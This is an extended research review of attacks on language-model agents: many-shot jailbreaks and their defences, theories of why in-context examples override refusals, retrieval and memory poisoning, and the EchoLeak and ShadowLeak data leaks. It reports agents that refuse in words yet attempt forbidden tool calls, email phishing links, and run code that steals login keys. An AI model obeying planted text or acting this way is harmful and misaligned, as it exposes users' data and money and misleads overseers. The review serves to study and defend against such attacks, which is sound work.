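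Developers can also defend a model by adding text to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against an attack with 205 demonstrations, which succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Placing examples of refusals before the attacker's text lowered the success rate only to 54%. Written warnings before and after the attacker's text lowered it to 2%, though nobody had yet measured how much such warnings would harm normal use.

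The refusals may have had so little effect because of their position. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed example of a refusal and varied its position. On Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the very end, after the attacker's request. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, and Llama refused only slightly more harmless requests.

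This defence needs remarkably few resources, but it may not hold up against an attacker who knows about the fixed refusal, because the four attacks used in the tests all predate the defence. The paper also gives two different attack success rates, 39.5% and 22.0%, for another model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 32 demonstrations and no defence. The rate with the defence was 3.5%, a large improvement on either figure.

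Safety instructions in the system prompt are a more common precaution, but the effect of combining them with examples varies. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that adding examples had different effects under two styles of system prompt. A developer who tests a safety prompt without examples may therefore misjudge how it performs once the operator adds them.

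### Competing explanations

The power law describes how fast the effect grows, but not why text in the context can override a model's training to refuse. Researchers have proposed at least four accounts of in-context learning that could explain this.

**Context as evidence.** In Bayesian accounts, the model starts with a prior, an initial weighting of the different ways an assistant might behave, and each example shifts the weighting. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put this in a formula. Leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, and simplifying the notation, it is

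log odds of the behaviour = b + γ·N^s

The odds are the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any examples, γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that makes each further example count for less.

With b = −4, γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the probability is 5% after one example, 27% after nine, 50% after 16, 73% after 25 and 98% after 64. The curve is S-shaped, so behaviour changes little at first and then quickly around a switch point at 16 examples. If safety training lowers b to −8, the switch point moves to 64. The model's behaviour then takes more examples to change, but it still changes, as Anil and colleagues observed.

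Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about five unwelcome personas and up to 128 examples. Its predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the model's behaviour on held-out data, and it predicted the switch points nearly as well. This would help developers who want to know in advance how much context is dangerous. But the tests used small models answering yes-or-no questions, which is very different from an agent deciding whether to run a command.

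Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training. The training lowered the model's prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the behaviour still came back. They concluded that training had made harmful behaviour less expected without making it harder to learn from context. They cautioned that their formulas' good fit doesn't prove that models use Bayesian reasoning, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well across seven models.

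Language models use attention heads to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some of these heads seem to condense a set of examples into a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), one of the original sources for this account, reports that adding such a vector to the model's internal activity can make it perform the task on a prompt without examples. On this account, harmful demonstrations would work by producing a vector for something like "answer harmful requests".

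*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributed much of in-context learning to induction heads, a simple kind of attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came next. If this is the main mechanism, a model that answers a harmful request after reading a hundred others with helpful answers is mostly copying a surface pattern.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled one kind at a time and measured how well the models still learned tasks from ten examples. Disabling function-vector heads made the models much worse at this. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads, provided the most important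 function-vector heads were left intact. The difference between the effects of disabling the two kinds grew with model size.

The study also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training and change later, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism. The tasks were harmless, and refusals may depend on different heads. Still, the result makes plain copying an unlikely explanation for how large models learn from examples in the context.

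**Temporary fine-tuning.** Chen and colleagues build on the work of Dherin and colleagues to argue that reading N harmful examples affects a model like N small steps of fine-tuning on them, except that the effect disappears when the context does. They tracked the internal activity that one fixed harmful request produced in two small models. As the number of harmful examples rose from 1 to 16, this activity moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues call reading examples and fine-tuning equivalent, which seems too strong. The mathematics is an approximation that holds for small changes, and Bayesian inference could also explain the drift, since each example adds evidence.

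### A test with mixed examples

These accounts all imply that more harmful examples will produce more harmful answers, so experiments that vary only the number of harmful examples can't show which account is right. The accounts predict different results when some of the examples are harmless.

If the model is copying a surface pattern, helpful answers to harmless questions should also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, since they too show a request followed by help. The same would be true if the examples produce a function vector for "answer whatever the user asks", while a vector for "answer harmful requests" would depend only on the harmful examples. In the simplest Bayesian account, harmless examples should make no difference, because a safe assistant and an unsafe one would both have answered those questions. The order of the examples shouldn't matter in that account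 either, because its formula contains only their number. If the context acts like fine-tuning, order could well matter, since later training steps can partly undo earlier ones.

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran this kind of test at the bank Capital One on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model received 1,404 harmful queries, twice each, after up to 128 examples in varying proportions. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal. The compliance rate is the share of responses not judged to be refusals, so it does not measure how useful the harmful answers would have been.

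The two kinds of example had different effects in every model. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose as the share of harmful examples increased, with the total number of examples held constant. This is evidence against the explanation that models only copy the surface features of the examples, and against any explanation in which the model learns only that "the assistant complies".

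Adding harmless examples while holding the number of harmful ones constant lowered compliance in Llama and Gemma. According to the equation Dai and Patel fitted to the results, raising the number of harmless examples from 0 to 31 would cut the odds of compliance by about half in Gemma and slightly less in Llama. In OLMo, harmless examples made no significant difference, as the simple Bayesian account predicts, and in GPT-OSS-20B they raised compliance very slightly.

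Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce Llama and Gemma's role as a "helpful and harmless assistant". A Bayesian can explain this by adding that role to the list of possible behaviours and treating each harmless example as evidence for it. But a theory is hard to refute if its supporters can add a new behaviour after every surprising result.

Recent examples also had more influence than earlier ones. With equal numbers of both kinds, changing only their order shifted the compliance rate by up to about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. This contradicts any formula that only counts examples. The order effect fits the idea of temporary fine-tuning better, and it agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a refusal works best at the end of the prompt. It doesn't settle the matter, because a model could weigh the examples as evidence and give more weight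 to the most recent ones.

In another experiment, Dai and Patel separated copying from compliance by giving every example answer the same cheerful opening phrase and checking whether the models reused it. Llama did so in 51.5% of its refusals, so it copied the wording without complying. Gemma reused the phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers and only 0.1% of its refusals. Surface copying evidently happens, at least in Llama, but it can't determine whether a model complies.

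No single theory explains all of this. The theories may be compatible in some respects, because the Bayesian formula describes a model's behaviour, while function vectors describe parts of its internal mechanism. A model could do something like weighing evidence by building and adjusting these vectors. For someone defending an agent, it is more useful to know that the number of harmful examples alone doesn't determine the risk.

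OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B largely resisted, and its compliance rate stayed low with every mixture and order. Dai and Patel guess that OpenAI trained it against many-shot attacks. If so, such training can work in a released model and not just in a small experiment. However, they tested it with at most 128 examples, and up to that number a higher C could produce the same result as a lower α.

How harmless examples affected OLMo also depended on the stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, they made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, as if it had learned only to be cooperative. This effect disappeared after preference optimisation, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The result comes from one model family. OLMo's developers publish versions from several stages of training, but few others release the intermediate versions needed to repeat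 the test.

### From chat answers to tool actions

These experiments all measured what models write in reply to a question. An agent also acts, and it may refuse a request in words but still attempt to carry it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. All six sometimes attempted a forbidden tool call and then declined the request in their final message. This still happened 219 times when the system prompt told the model to check that every action was authorised.

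*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) made the comparison more directly by posing each harmful request to five open models, once in plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Both versions of a request had the same intent, but the second named the tools, so wording may account for part of the gap. A safety reminder in the system prompt reduced the figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

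Training a model on written refusals doesn't reliably stop it from searching for harmful material. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that start such a search and then refuse in their written reply. Fine-tuning on plain-text refusals carried over to the search in some models but not others, and the positive results came from a small pilot.

None of these three studies gave the models harmful demonstrations, but they suggest that refusals are often weaker when an agent acts than when it answers in chat. In the power law, tool actions may start from a lower C than chat answers, in which case fewer demonstrations would be enough. Agents also imitate actions as well as words. The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied copied their own past actions from retrieved records, although those tasks were harmless.

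Other factors can make agents harder to attack with examples in the context. A record of an agent's work can be much longer than a question and answer, so fewer records fit in the context. A permission check outside the model can also block a tool call, regardless of what the model has learned from the examples. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, such checks reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, though the models attempted forbidden calls just as often.

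Evidence on newer commercial models is limited and mixed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, plain many-shot attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 32 demonstrations, and 12.1% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 even with 256. These figures suggest that the 2024 attack had become much less effective. But *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 complied in none of 50 trials without harmful examples and in 94% of trials with five.

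This evidence comes from one purpose-built attack on one model, and the test measured answers instead of actions. Still, it shows that an attacker does not always need hundreds of examples, as the older results might suggest, so a limit on prompt length cannot be relied on to keep an agent safe. It is still unknown how many examples an attacker would need against tool-using agents built on the newest models, since researchers have mostly tested harmful demonstrations on chat answers and have tested tool actions without demonstrations.

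## How planted documents reach an agent

A many-shot attacker writes harmful examples directly into the prompt. An outsider who can't do that depends on the agent's search to retrieve the planted text. The search returns only a handful of passages at a time, so the model may never read the planted text.

### The chain of conditions

Planted text does harm through an agent's actions only if four things happen in order. The text enters a store that the agent searches (call this E). The search returns the text for a query that somebody actually makes (R). The model follows the text, by obeying its instructions or believing its claims (F). The agent then takes a harmful action that its tools and permissions allow (A). The probability of the whole chain is

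P(harm) = P(E) × P(R | E) × P(F | E, R) × P(A | E, R, F)

where the upright bar means "given". P(R | E), for example, is the chance that the search returns the text given that it is in the store. The formula doesn't assume that the four events are independent, since each factor takes the earlier events as given.

Suppose the online shop's knowledge base imports posts from a public customer forum, and an outsider posts a forged returns policy there. With invented numbers, the chain for one refund request might look like this:

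| Condition | What has to happen | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The moderators leave the post up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retrieval | The search returns the post for the request | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Following | The model applies the forged policy | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Action | The payment system pays without a person's approval | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The outsider has a 3% chance of success with this one request. But the post only has to get past the moderators once, and then every refund request gives it another chance. Once it is in the store, each request succeeds with probability 0.06, so the chance of at least one success in 20 requests is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of entry gives roughly 35%. This treats the 20 requests as independent, which overstates the risk to the shop, since a model that rejects the forged policy once will probably reject it again.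 Still, a low success rate per query is little reassurance when an agent handles hundreds of queries a day.

The same chain applies to planted memory records, and it also helps in interpreting the research. Most studies set at least one of the factors to 1 and measure the others, so the meaning of a reported 90% success rate depends on which factors the study measured.

### Five texts in a million

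A few planted texts can fill an agent's retrieved context even when the store is large. Five texts in a store of a million are only 0.0005% of it, but if the agent retrieves five passages per query and the planted texts are the five closest to the query, it retrieves nothing else. The other 999,995 texts don't affect the answer, however accurate they are, because the model never receives them. Adding another million passages on other subjects wouldn't displace the planted ones.

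In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this on three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). They picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each set, chose a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question. The attacker could add texts to the knowledge base but couldn't read it, and couldn't query the model that wrote the answers. In the stricter of two versions, the attacker also had no access to the retriever. An attack succeeded if the chosen wrong answer appeared in the reply.

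The abstract reports a 90% success rate. In the stricter version, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the rates were 97%, 99% and 91% on the three sets, and the lowest rate for any of eight models on any set was 88%. The researchers also checked some replies by hand and got similar figures. Without an attack, the PaLM 2 system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly, so it wasn't very reliable, but its ordinary mistakes would rarely match the answer the attacker chose.

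Zou and colleagues argue that a planted text must satisfy two conditions, which correspond to R and F in the chain. Their comparisons on Natural Questions support this. When the search returned the planted texts every time but the texts didn't support the wrong answer, the attack succeeded for 3% of questions. When the texts were designed to steer the model but the search never returned them, it succeeded for 2%.

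The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages, because the attacker planted only five texts per question and genuine ones filled the remaining places. Retrieving more passages may therefore be an easy defense against this attack, though it was less useful against later ones.

### One text per question

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, thought that planting five texts per question was unrealistic because it takes more effort and makes discovery more likely. They tested 50 questions from Natural Questions on an unpoisoned system and found that, for most questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant. Five planted texts would therefore outnumber the genuine evidence.

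Zhang and colleagues allowed the attacker only one text per question. They otherwise stayed close to the earlier design, using the same three question sets, 100 questions from each and five retrieved passages per question. The attacker knew the correct answer to each question but couldn't see the store, the retriever's internals or the answering model. An attack again counted as successful if the system gave the attacker's wrong answer. Across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the two variants of the attack succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions. When Zhang and colleagues limited the stricter version of PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it succeeded for 52% to 83%.

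The newer attack succeeded about as often when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five. With 30, the planted text was about 3% of the retrieved passages, and it still usually determined the answer. So an attack doesn't require a large share of the context, just as it doesn't require a large share of the store. The models' answers evidently don't depend on how many passages support each one, and one passage that seems more credible can outweigh several others.

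The attack makes the mild assumption that the attacker knows the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker could ask the system beforehand. That would work for a public chatbot but not for a company's internal assistant, which outsiders can't use.

Both studies also assume that the attacker can get documents into the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and by noting that anyone can publish a web page. For a private knowledge base, they suggest that an insider could plant the documents. An outsider would need a channel that the company leaves open, such as a support form or an inbox, so P(E) could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the company.

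### Would anyone retrieve it?

A bigger weakness of the experiments is that the attacker knows the question in advance and tailors the text to it, whereas real users choose their own questions and wording. Much of the research on indirect prompt injection avoids this problem by putting the planted text directly into the context, for example by having the user ask about the "latest email" when the attacker sent it. Such experiments measure what happens after retrieval, with P(R | E) set to 1.

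In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would return a planted text. They used 11 standard document collections, which covered subjects from finance to medicine and held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one text containing an instruction and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. When they planted the instruction unchanged, the search did not return it in any of the collections. On this evidence, many published success rates describe attacks that would have failed because the planted text would not have reached the model.

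However, the planted text in this test was a general instruction unrelated to the query, so it is not surprising that the search did not return it. False statements about the query's subject work much better. Zou and colleagues also tried plain false statements, with nothing added to help them rank, and these succeeded for 69% of questions on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and all of them on HotpotQA. The retrieval barrier therefore protects an agent far better from unrelated instructions than from, for example, a forged returns policy, which is close to any query about returns.

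Chang and colleagues then showed that an attacker can overcome the barrier for instructions too. Their attacker could add one item to the store and submit text to the encoder through its public interface, but couldn't see the store's contents or the internals of any model. When the item contained text optimised for a particular query, the search returned it almost every time on seven of the 11 collections, and typically more than 80% of the time on the harder ones. Encoder fees were as little as $0.21 per query.

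The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the query, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. The researchers measured this match by the cosine similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document. On NFCorpus, a small medical collection, the similarity averaged about 0.64 and the attack never failed. On MS-MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 where it failed. A company is thus somewhat harder to attack on a subject if it has several good documents about it, and easy to attack on questions its documents barely cover.

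This answers only part of the objection. Chang and colleagues no longer assumed that the planted text would be retrieved, but they still chose the query in advance. Their attacker also had to know or guess which encoder the target used. Text optimised with one encoder often worked on related ones, but in one test, text optimised with a small open encoder reached the top five results for only 10% of queries when the target used OpenAI's encoder. The tests also covered only vector search, without the keyword matching and rerankers that many working systems add, and the researchers accept that these might weaken the attack.

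Some attacks try to cover many questions with a few texts. Tran and colleagues describe several in their survey, and two of the three main examples assume that the attacker can see inside the retriever. They also note that the success of one of these attacks depends on how well the attacker's sample of queries represents what users ask. An attacker who knows a business can probably guess some of its customers' common questions, such as how to get a refund. This makes the assumption of a known query more plausible, but nobody in these studies measured how well outsiders guess.

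### From wrong answers to harmful actions

The attacks on question-answering systems produce false answers. These can do harm if someone relies on them, say for a medical dose or a bank account number, but that person still has a chance to notice the error. An agent with tools can send the email or make the payment itself. A high rate of wrong answers does not imply an equally high rate of harmful actions, or vice versa.

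Chang and colleagues tested both. For wrong answers, they tried to make a dozen open models reply "Yes" to every question. They describe the attack as reliable across nearly all models and collections, but the chart in the conference version of *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* shows success rates from 10% to 100%. The average is about 65%, which is still high for one planted document.

To test actions, they built an email assistant that could search a mailbox, send messages, look up contacts and run code. The mailbox came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real emails from the collapsed energy company. They generated ten questions that the mailbox's owner might ask, such as how a certain approval process works, and planted one email for each. They also tested a team of agents, in which one agent searched the mailbox, another ran code, and a third assigned the work. The figures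 below are for the version of the attack whose text matched the queries most closely. The search returned its planted emails at least 98% of the time.

| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent gives the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| A single agent sends an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| A single agent sends an email that passes the planted instructions on | 18% | 64% |
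| A single agent sends a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| A single agent runs code that steals private login keys | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs code that steals private login keys | 80% | 36% |

Making the agent do something harmful was much easier here than making it say something false, the reverse of what one might expect. GPT-4o sent phishing links to the whole contact list in 98% of trials but gave the attacker's answer in only 16%. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resists text that looks openly dangerous, such as suspicious code, but readily completes routine email work. Emailing a contact list is routine, and only the content of the message makes it harmful.

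The more capable GPT-4o was safer than GPT-4o-mini when a single agent had to run the code, but much less safe as part of a team. The researchers think this is because the agent running the code received it from a teammate and never saw the planted email or the user's request, so nothing in its context would have shown that the code was out of place. This is plausible, but they also adapted the planted text for the team, which may explain some of the difference. Each percentage comes from only 50 runs, with ten questions repeated five times. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

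These agents had almost no protection at the last step of the chain, because they could run code and email anyone without a person's approval. If the assistant had needed approval to email the whole contact list, the model might have been just as likely to try, but the 98% figure would have depended on how carefully someone read the approval request.

The source of the text can also affect whether an agent follows it. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave credit card details to Anthropic's Computer Use, an agent that operates a web browser, and tested whether a fake shop could obtain them. The agent entered the details in all 10 trials when it reached the shop through a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the shop's address directly. They conclude that the agent trusted Reddit as an established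 site and extended that trust to the linked page.

Li and colleagues showed the agent the post directly, so they too set the chance of retrieval to 1. They also invented an obscure product, partly to avoid catching real shoppers. Ten trials with an early web agent can't give a precise rate, but the gap between 10 and 0 is too large to be due to chance. The gap also shows that testing an agent only on obviously untrustworthy pages can make it look much safer than it is.

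### EchoLeak

Laboratory agents usually have fewer safeguards than commercial products, but EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that the whole attack chain could work in a product that thousands of businesses used.

Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It retrieves material from the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and that email goes into the mailbox Copilot searches. P(E) was therefore close to 1 for an attacker whose message got through the spam filter.

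Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found that such an email could make Copilot send internal data to an outside server. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched for the user, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker couldn't read the company's files at will, but Copilot could fetch a confidential file to answer an employee's question and then leak it.

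The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though the victim did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the employee later asking Copilot a question. The search retrieves the attacker's email along with internal material, and the leak happens when the answer appears. Getting the email retrieved was difficult here too. Ravia writes that an email suited to one subject would have had a relatively poor chance of being found, so the team made theirs turn up for questions on various topics. They didn't publish a success rate.

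Copilot had several defences, including a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, but the attack got past them all. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but the attack only needed it to write an answer, because the way the application displayed that answer let data out. Operators who judge an agent's risk by its list of tools could easily overlook that writing an answer can itself be a harmful action.

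Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month, so customers didn't have to install anything, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time. He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it.

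There is no sign that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record of the flaw, includes a 14 June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". It also gives two severity scores out of 10, a critical 9.3 from Microsoft and a high 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working AI product, but this is true only of the researchers' own demonstration. EchoLeak is good evidence that the attack was possible in a deployed system, but it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

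Accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to the Aim Labs page, organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. Either way, the default configuration left customers exposed, and ignoring all outside email would make an email assistant much less useful.

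Later in 2025, other researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, as summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The agent had access to a user's Gmail account and the web, and a single email with hidden instructions led it to send private data from the inbox to an outside address. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time they tested it. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the outgoing request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or their company's security software, so the company couldn't conclude from its own logs that nobody had taken its data.

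## How bad examples persist in an agent's memory

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak took data while the attacker's email was in the agent's context. An agent with memory can save part of what it reads, so planted text may keep affecting its work long after the email is gone. If an attacker gets an invented record into that memory, the agent can later retrieve it as one of its own past successes and imitate it through in-context learning.

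### Instructions, false facts and bad examples

An attacker can plant an instruction, a false fact or a bad example in an agent's memory. For the online shop, a bad example might be a fake record of the agent paying a refund without checking the order.

The bad example is probably the hardest to recognise. It contains no command, and comparing it with the shop's policy may not expose it, since the shop might really skip the check for cheap goods. The record may be false only in that the case never happened. To discover that, a reviewer would need to know where the record came from, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that current agents have no robust way to track this.

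They also tested four prompt-injection detectors on text planted for an agent to save. The best one flagged 84% of the text that contained commands or other obvious signs of manipulation, but only 43% of the text that didn't. The latter included false facts as well as invented successes, so the 43% isn't specific to bad examples.

### How a record outlives the attacker

Before a record can do harm, the agent has to write it to memory. Dash and colleagues identify four ways this can happen:

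- The agent obeys an explicit request to remember something.
- A standing rule in the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model judges what is useful.
- The software condenses a long history into memory when the context fills up or the session ends.
- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

In the other three cases, the model decides what to keep, so it can save a bad example without an explicit request if the example looks useful.

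The record stays in the agent's memory until a similar task leads the agent to retrieve and imitate it. If the new task appears to succeed, the agent may save that task too, adding another bad example that the agent itself produced.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe the write step with a short formula:

M(j+1) = F(M(j), C(j))

After each session, the agent updates its memory from what it read and did. An attacker needs access only until this update copies the planted text into memory. Taking down a malicious web page before then would end the attack, but afterwards the text stays in the agent's memory even if the page is gone.

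The attack is even harder to undo when agents copy the bad examples. *EvoMAL* (2026) tested coding agents that write reusable skills by imitating ones they retrieve from a shared library. After reading a planted skill, agents built on six different models wrote, stored and ran their own malicious skills, and the problem persisted after the researchers removed the planted ones. A check of who wrote the remaining malicious skills would correctly identify the agents.

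### Attackers who can write to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker with a great deal of access, who could add records directly to the agent's memory store and see inside the encoder. The attack also worked only when a user's request contained a trigger phrase the attacker had chosen.

The researchers tested three agents, each built on GPT-3.5 or Llama 3. They added 20 bad experiences to a driving agent's memory of 23,000 to make the car stop suddenly. They added four bad records to the 10,000 passages that a question-answering agent searched. They also added two bad cases to a hospital-records agent's memory of 700 to make it delete patient data.

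The abstract reports an average success rate of at least 80%, with under 0.1% of records poisoned and at most a 1% drop in performance on normal tasks. The 80% matches the success rate for retrieval. The agent retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of trials on average, while the attack achieved its final goal, such as a collision, in 62.6% of trials. The poison rate was about 0.09% for the driving agent and 0.04% for the question-answering agent, but 0.29% for the hospital agent.

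Even 62.6% may be too high. In one version of the hospital agent, the model chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, yet the reported rate of achieving the final goal was 68.9%. That measure seems to count some failures that the planted records didn't cause.

The finding that a few records are enough is better supported, since retrieval still succeeded in 62% of trials on average with a single planted record. But the attacker needs to be able to edit the store and get a chosen phrase into other people's requests, which is close to the access an insider has.

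### Attackers who only use the agent

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed both requirements. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests and read the replies. Those requests led the agent to write the bad records into its own memory, and the agent retrieved them later when another user asked about a particular patient, drug or product.

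| Agent | Underlying model | What the attacker wanted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | GPT-4 | Look up the wrong patient | 57.0% |
| Hospital records | GPT-4 | Substitute a different medication | 90.0% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4 | Choose a different product | 77.4% |
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | Choose a different product | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 | Give a wrong answer | 68.9% |
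| Exam questions | GPT-4o | Give a wrong answer | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a bad record, and the attack then succeeded for 76.8% of the victims' requests, meaning that the agent's response contained the attacker's reasoning steps. Performance on unrelated requests hardly changed for the hospital and shopping agents but fell by 10 percentage points on the exam questions.

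These memories were very small. The hospital agent started with four records and then handled 50 ordinary requests and 15 from the attacker, so bad records made up about a fifth of its memory or more. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate at making the agent look up the wrong patient fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate stayed above 80% for the attacks involving medications and shopping. An online shop could easily get 100 requests a day, and the study doesn't establish what would happen with thousands of genuine records.

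The attack also needs a memory that several users share. Developers might build one because an agent learns faster from all users' cases than from one user's. If each user had a separate memory, attackers would mostly poison their own unless they took over someone else's account.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, reduced the attacker's contact with the agent to a single interaction. Their attack steered the agent's later answers on a chosen topic towards a preset output without affecting other topics. It worked with several memory systems and models. However, the planted text included a command, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent imitating an example.

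### Attackers who only publish text

An attacker who can't use the agent has to plant bad examples in something the agent reads. Srivastava and He (2025, *MemoryGraft*) did this with a document of the kind that accompanies a software project. They tested DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent read the document and ran the code in it, which built a memory of 110 past tasks. Ten of these showed unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks or sending data to an outside server.

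The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests, such as cleaning a dataset. It retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 of them (48%) were bad, although bad records made up only 9% of the store. The agent searched by both keyword and vector, and a bad record needed to rank highly in only one of these searches to be retrieved.

This result measures only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent goes on to adopt the shortcuts, but they don't report how often. Their claim is plausible, because Xiong and colleagues found that agents follow retrieved records closely. The attack also requires more access than it appears to. Srivastava and He describe their setting as close to one in which the attacker knows the system's internals, because the attacker knows which files the agent will read. The agent must also run code from a document, and an attacker who can count on that could often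 do damage immediately. Planting records in memory would mainly let the damage continue in later sessions and reach other people who use the same store.

In *Zombie Agents*, the attacker controlled only web pages that the agent visited during harmless tasks. Yang, He and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash with two kinds of memory, one of which dropped the oldest text as new text came in. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared from this memory, but the attack made the agent keep renewing the planted text, which was still there after 20 later tasks.

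The other memory was a searchable store of 3,000 records. The agent saved about 240 copies of the planted text in it, compared with about 100 for ordinary planted instructions. But this took 300 tasks that the researchers had designed to lead the agent to the malicious page, which is far more exposure than a single chance visit.

The agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of later tasks when its memory kept the history word for word. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent saved its reflections on the history, and to between 3% and 15% when it distilled the history into lessons. Rewriting the history apparently discards much of the planted text as noise. But this protection may reduce performance, since agents can do better at ordinary work when they keep the original history.

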